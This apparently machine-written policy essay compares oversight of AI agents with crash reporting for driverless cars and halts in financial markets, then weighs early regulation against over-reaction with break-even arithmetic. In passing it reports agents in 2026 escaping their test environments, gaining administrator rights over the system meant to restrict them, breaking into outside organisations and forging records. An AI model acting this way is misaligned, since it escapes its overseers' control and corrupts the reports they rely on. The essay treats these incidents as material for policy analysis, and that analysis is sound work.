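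Which legal rules apply to a car already depends on its level of automation, but companies can influence that level through how they design and describe the product. Tesla long classed "Full Self-Driving" as level 2 because the driver had to keep watching the road. Approval buttons create the same loophole for AI agents, since a company can class an agent as supervised if a person has to approve its actions.

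NHTSA has revised the order three times. The first revision, in August 2021, changed little of substance. According to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, the second took effect in May 2023 and, among other changes, gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and redefined when a system was "engaged". The third, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect that June.

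The third revision mostly made reporting easier. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a fatal crash, and they no longer have to file monthly reports or repeat a report that another company has filed. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists a new requirement to report damage above $1,000, but this loosened the rule for the most automated cars, since companies previously had to report any damage.

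Despite rumours that the new administration would abolish the crash-reporting order, its basic structure survived, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the changes for doing little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA warns that its totals can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one. The totals also can't show whether one company's cars are safer than another's without the number of miles driven.

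### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

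Cruise met regulators the next day and played them a video of the crash, but its staff didn't tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

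On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It said the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and then $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

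The fines were tiny for a company of that size, so losing the permits must have hurt far more. It is harder to say whether the suspension ended the service. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. But a company that has lost its permits and its chief executive is a much less attractive investment, and Cruise's handling of the crash harmed its standing at least as much as the crash itself did.

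California let Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, keep running driverless taxis on the same streets. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common.

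Kusano and most of his co-authors worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. But the crash data came from reports that NHTSA requires, so the company could not legally leave out embarrassing crashes. The industry regarded this reporting duty as a burden, but the reports provided some of the best evidence in its favour.

The study covers too few miles to compare Waymo with human drivers on deaths. Roughly 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so about 0.7 deaths would be expected from human drivers over the distance in the study, and a Waymo count of zero or one would be very weak evidence either way. The injury figures are much stronger evidence, and they suggest that banning all driverless taxis after the Cruise crash would have led to more injuries.

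### What carries over to AI agents

Reporting is the easiest of these measures to copy. NHTSA requires crash reports regardless of intent or whether the maker was careless. The requirement also covers test vehicles on public roads. An equivalent rule for agents would require a report whenever one reaches an outside system without permission, even during training or testing. That would close the gap left by the kill switch bill, which exempts structured tests.

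Preset limits should also help, because they can stop software faster than a person can understand what it is doing. A company could limit how much an agent may spend or how many outside systems it may contact. But limits on quantity would not have protected PocketOS, where a single command deleted the database.

The larger difference is that Knight's software could not work around a limit. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the service that was supposed to restrict their access. A limit on a capable agent therefore has to run on a system that the agent can't change, and somebody has to test whether that is still true as agents improve.

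Halts are useful too, but their effects depend on how they are designed. The five-second pause in Chicago applied to everyone in one market, while the firms' separate pauses left another market with fewer buyers. The Cruise taxi did some of its worst damage while trying to reach a safe place to stop. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records could also leave those records in a worse state than before. Developers should therefore decide in advance what state an agent should leave its work in when it is stopped, and practise stopping it.

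In August 2015, the market-wide halt failed because it depended on an index full of old prices. An alarm for AI agents could fail in the same way if it relies on the agents' own accounts of their work, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records.

### Why markets and roads were easier

Before either technology caused trouble, each regulator knew which companies it was responsible for and had the power to act, even though agencies shared authority. The SEC and CFTC both oversaw the markets, and Cruise answered to both state and federal agencies. California could suspend Cruise's permits because the company had needed them to operate. No regulator had that option with OpenAI, which needed no permit to test its agents.

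Markets and roads also have clearer boundaries. An exchange records every order and can cancel a bad trade the same day, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a stolen password or be sure that every copy of a file has been deleted. A car crash usually leaves damage that somebody notices, whereas most of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 didn't notice the break-in. NHTSA's order works partly because a driver, a hospital or the police may know about a crash that a company fails to report. To find unreported incidents involving agents, a regulator would need some way to search the developers' own records.

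Measurement may be the hardest part of driverless car regulation to copy. Regulators can count injuries per million miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers, but agents have no equivalent of a mile. An hour an agent spends searching government websites is riskier than an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet. Researchers could still calculate rates for narrower kinds of work, such as unauthorised access per million web research tasks, but they would need companies to report how many tasks went well as well as which ones went wrong.

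## Weighing early action against over-reaction

Regulators have no measure of the danger from AI agents, comparable to injuries per million miles, to weigh against the cost of a rule. But they can work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a given rule to be worth its cost.

### A break-even test

Let *p* be the probability that a serious uncontained incident happens while a measure is in force. This means an agent leaves its assigned environment and does grave damage. Let *L* be the loss from that incident, *e* the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and *C* the measure's full cost, including side effects. The measure is worth taking when

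$$p \times e \times L > C$$

If *C* is the larger side, the measure is an over-reaction.

In an example with invented numbers, a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of the 1,000-unit loss from an incident. The measure is justified if the probability of the incident is at least 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. If the measure prevented only 2% of the loss, that threshold would rise to 5%.

The test is crude. It ignores smaller benefits, such as fewer deleted databases. It also treats a small certain loss as equal to a small chance of a huge one, whereas people who insure their houses accept the small loss to avoid that risk. Both flaws make the test too strict. But *e* can be negative, as it was when safeguards kept American models from helping Hugging Face's investigators and made the defence harder.

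### How much a record of limited harm proves

None of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents is known to have hurt anyone. People who favour restraint can fairly cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that each incident has the same chance *q* of turning serious, and that incidents are independent of one another. The chance that *n* incidents all end without serious harm is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians take the value of *q* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time as a 95% upper bound:

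$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 20 incidents was serious, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is about 14%. With 300 incidents, it is about 1%. The approximation for this bound is known as the rule of three. Public accounts describe about 20 intrusions from training and testing in detail. A registry can reach 300 cases only by including weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone was harmed, and those had little chance of turning serious.

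Even if each incident had only a 1% chance of being serious, the chance of at least one serious incident in the next 100 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below the 0.5% in the example, the chance per incident would have to be below about 1 in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 60,000 comparable incidents, none of them serious. The record so far therefore can't show that the measure in the example would be an over-reaction.

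It can't show that the measure is justified either. The 14% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the chance that the next incident will be a disaster. We would expect the same record if the true chance were zero.

### Shared causes and improving models

The incidents of 2026 were not independent. Several came from exercises built by one testing firm, Irregular, and in other cases later agents used keys or accounts that earlier ones had left behind. A clean record across these incidents is therefore less reassuring than their number suggests. If 20 incidents amount to only five separate trials, the upper bound rises from 14% to 45%.

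The same mistake makes the forecast chance of at least one serious incident too high. Suppose each of the next 100 incidents has a 1% chance of being serious, but they come in ten batches of ten, and either every incident in a batch is serious or none is. The chance of at least one serious incident then falls from 63% to about 10%. The average number of serious incidents stays the same, because a bad batch would contain ten. Incidents would cluster this way if thousands of companies used one model and shared its weakness.

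The incidents aren't comparable either, because the agents keep getting better. If an agent gets out but can't do much, the lack of serious harm is little evidence of what a more capable successor would do. An upper bound on the risk based on older agents is therefore too low for newer ones. If the chance of serious harm per incident started at 1% and doubled after every 25 incidents, the chance of serious harm at least once in 100 incidents would be 98%.

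Some differences suggest a lower risk. Companies learn from incidents, and OpenAI caught its September escape within days. If better safeguards halved the 1% chance after every 25 incidents, the chance over 100 incidents would be 38%. Many of the agents in 2026 also lacked the safeguards that products have, so their record may exaggerate the danger from products.

The public count is also incomplete, because victims overlook quiet intrusions more easily than disasters. The true number of harmless incidents is probably higher, which would make any one incident less likely to turn serious. But more incidents in the past also suggest more in the future, so the expected number of serious ones stays roughly the same.

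### The cost of waiting

One reason to act before the evidence arrives is that control may get harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this the dilemma of control in 1980. In his version, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people could control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow". In the test's terms, *p* is hardest to estimate when *C* is lowest.

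People often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, but it is equally a reason to be wary of acting in ignorance. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where nobody knew that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs.

He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them take a long time to undo. The data centres that train frontier models fit this description well. He also thought that competition between companies or countries narrows the options people consider and weakens their criticism. The argument that America can't regulate AI because China would win may reflect this effect.

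The best objection to Collingridge comes from critics, cited by Genus and Stirling, who think people can steer a technology while they are still working out what it is for. In their view, a technology doesn't simply pass from controllable and unknown to known and uncontrollable. Events in 2026 partly support this view. AI models had been in wide use for years, yet one order from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 worldwide.

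That worked because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. No order could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so waiting is riskier for open-weight models than for company-hosted ones. Waiting becomes even riskier once hospitals or banks depend on a model, because switching it off would itself cause harm.

### When people stop asking how likely it is

Critics of hasty laws can draw on *Probability Neglect* (2002), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Governments then come under pressure to regulate heavily against unlikely dangers.

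His clearest evidence is a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imagined experiment. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than 50% more to avoid a danger that was 99 times as likely.

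Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average answer by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it in gruesome terms. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant.

The July transcripts, in which agents volunteer for sacrifice and forge records, could lead a legislator to overlook how likely the danger is. A bill's supporters could check for this by asking whether they would still want the bill if the danger were a hundredth as likely as they believed. If they would want it whatever it costs, they are probably not taking likelihood into account.

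Sunstein himself raises the strongest objection to his argument in a footnote, where he concedes that people might do well to focus on the worst case when they can't assign a probability to a danger. Nobody has a reliable probability for a disaster caused by AI agents, so it is hard to accuse anyone of ignoring that probability.

Neglecting probability also makes people too calm. In another study that Sunstein cites, people learned that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. They treated the risk as zero, although it adds up over a lifetime of driving. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein therefore treats neglect of disasters as a problem alongside hysteria, and suggests reminding people of times when things did go wrong. What political scientists call focusing events can serve as such reminders, for better or worse. Before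 July, American voters looked more complacent than hysterical about AI, since most of those who thought extinction likely still ranked other issues above it.

There is also a democratic objection. A reviewer in America called Sunstein's response to public fear paternalistic. Voters may still be entitled to know about a risk even if they misjudge it, so probability neglect is a poor reason to keep incidents from them.

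### Precaution against catastrophe

Sunstein (2006) also makes one of the better cases for acting early, arguing in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And for some dangers, nobody can estimate a probability.

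In the break-even test, a catastrophe has a very large *L*. If the loss is a million units instead of a thousand, the measure in the example breaks even at a probability of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. With a large enough loss, the test will therefore justify almost any measure that someone thinks might help, so there is good reason to be suspicious of arguments that rest on *L* alone.

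The principle is also hard to apply when both choices could end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks losing the AI race to China would be a disaster can invoke it against a pause as easily as someone who fears runaway agents can invoke it for one. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, defends only weak versions of precaution, which hold that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. A stronger rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

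The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks of taking a precaution and of not taking it are often far from equal. For example, conserving energy can avoid the need for some offshore oil wells and carries no appreciable risk of its own. This is a fair answer for harmless precautions, such as requiring a company to tell someone that its agent got into their server, but not for halting frontier research for several years.

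### Over-reaction by mistake and on purpose

Many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much. In *Policy overreaction*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2012) uses this finding to explain policies that do too much or come too soon. He distinguishes officials who overestimated the information they had from those who judged it accurately and still went too far. So better information about agents would reduce the danger of over-reaction but wouldn't remove it.

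Maor later argued, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, that governments sometimes over-react on purpose and succeed. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks lent freely although nobody could be sure what the collateral was worth. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks and cut this to $475 billion once the panic had passed. In 2012 Mario Draghi, head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. He meant to overwhelm doubters, and a careful statement of costs would have undermined the promise.

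The difficulty with this theory is that a response that succeeds at a reasonable cost doesn't look like an over-reaction. If lending freely stopped a collapse, its benefits may well have exceeded its costs. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines over-reaction by costs and benefits that can be objective, perceived or both, and treats it as partly a matter of interpretation, so people can easily use the word as an insult. When a rule prevents a disaster, people also see its costs but not the harm they avoided. The fair test is whether the rule was worth its costs given what officials could have known when they adopted it.

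Banking also differs from AI oversight in that panic was part of the harm, so an overwhelming response could calm it. A forceful presidential speech would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

Maor also describes under-reaction, where a government's policy brings a smaller net benefit than an alternative would have. He thinks this too can be a deliberate choice. *Incomplete assessments*, on the response to Covid-19, recommends asking both whether policies went too far and whether they came too late. Opponents of an AI bill who list its costs address only the first question.

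### Why the answer differs by measure

Arguments about whether to "regulate AI" group together very different measures. This table again uses invented figures, with a loss of 1,000 units throughout, to show how much the break-even probability can vary.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability | What happens if it proves mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | Congress repeals the duty and companies stop filing |
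| Licence to develop frontier models | 10 | 30% | 3.3% | Repeal doesn't bring back firms that gave up, and licensed firms may resist it |
| Ban on frontier development | 100 | 60% | 17% | Work can resume, but the lost time is gone and research teams may have scattered |

The ban prevents the most harm of the options in the table, but it needs by far the strongest evidence. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should support reporting and oppose the other two. That position is consistent, though each side in a debate might count that person as a supporter.

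A more exact comparison would count only what each measure adds to the ones before it. If reports already prevent some of the loss, a licence can prevent only part of what is left, so the licence's break-even probability rises a little.

Reversing a law is easier than reversing its effects. The order against Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, but customers who had moved to another model didn't have to come back. On a larger scale, repealing the European privacy law now wouldn't replace the apps that developers didn't build because of it.

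Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes the value of keeping options open from the loss of something unique. A stolen password fits neither idea well, because the theft cannot be undone but the owner can easily change the password. For AI oversight, the value of keeping options open matters more, and it favours measures that let regulators learn more before they commit.

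A second invented example shows how much that can be worth. Suppose a licence costs 5 units and would halve the 1,000-unit loss from an incident. The probability of the incident is either 0.1% or 2%, and officials think the two are equally likely.

- If they adopt the licence now, it prevents 5.25 units of loss on average, for a net gain of 0.25.
- If reports first reveal which probability is right, they adopt it only in the dangerous case. It then brings a net gain of 5, or 2.5 on average.

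The reports are worth up to 2.25 units here, even if they prevent no harm themselves. This assumes that officials can use them to settle the matter before the disaster happens, which is optimistic. The information is worth less the longer officials wait.

Reporting can also fail. OpenAI staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. A warning is useful only if the person who gets it can act on it and does. A law that overwhelmed a small office with thousands of trivial reports would prevent almost nothing, so its break-even probability would be much higher than 0.2%.

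### Which inputs the two sides dispute

The sharpest dispute is over *p*, mainly how fast it is changing. People who call July a warning shot expect better agents to make serious incidents more likely, while Cal Newport and others who play it down expect competent security to keep them rare. The limited harm so far is compatible with either view.

People disagree even more about *L*. A bad incident could mean a costly outage or the mass deaths that Paul Christiano considers possible. But stolen data and failed services are expensive enough to justify reporting, even without the larger estimate.

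Opponents of regulation argue mostly about *C*. Mike Johnson's warning about China is a claim that delay would be extremely damaging. Scott Kupor's version, that adversaries would carry on if America slowed down, is also a claim about *e*, because a pause prevents less harm if dangerous agents arrive from elsewhere. His argument therefore counts twice against a pause, but it is only a weak objection to a duty to report incidents, since filing a report doesn't slow anyone down much.

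Supporters of strong measures say little about *e*, or whether those measures would work. They tend to argue that the danger is grave and then propose a rule, as though the danger alone justified it. Kate Klonick's objection to the kill switch bill, by contrast, was about whether that particular measure would work.
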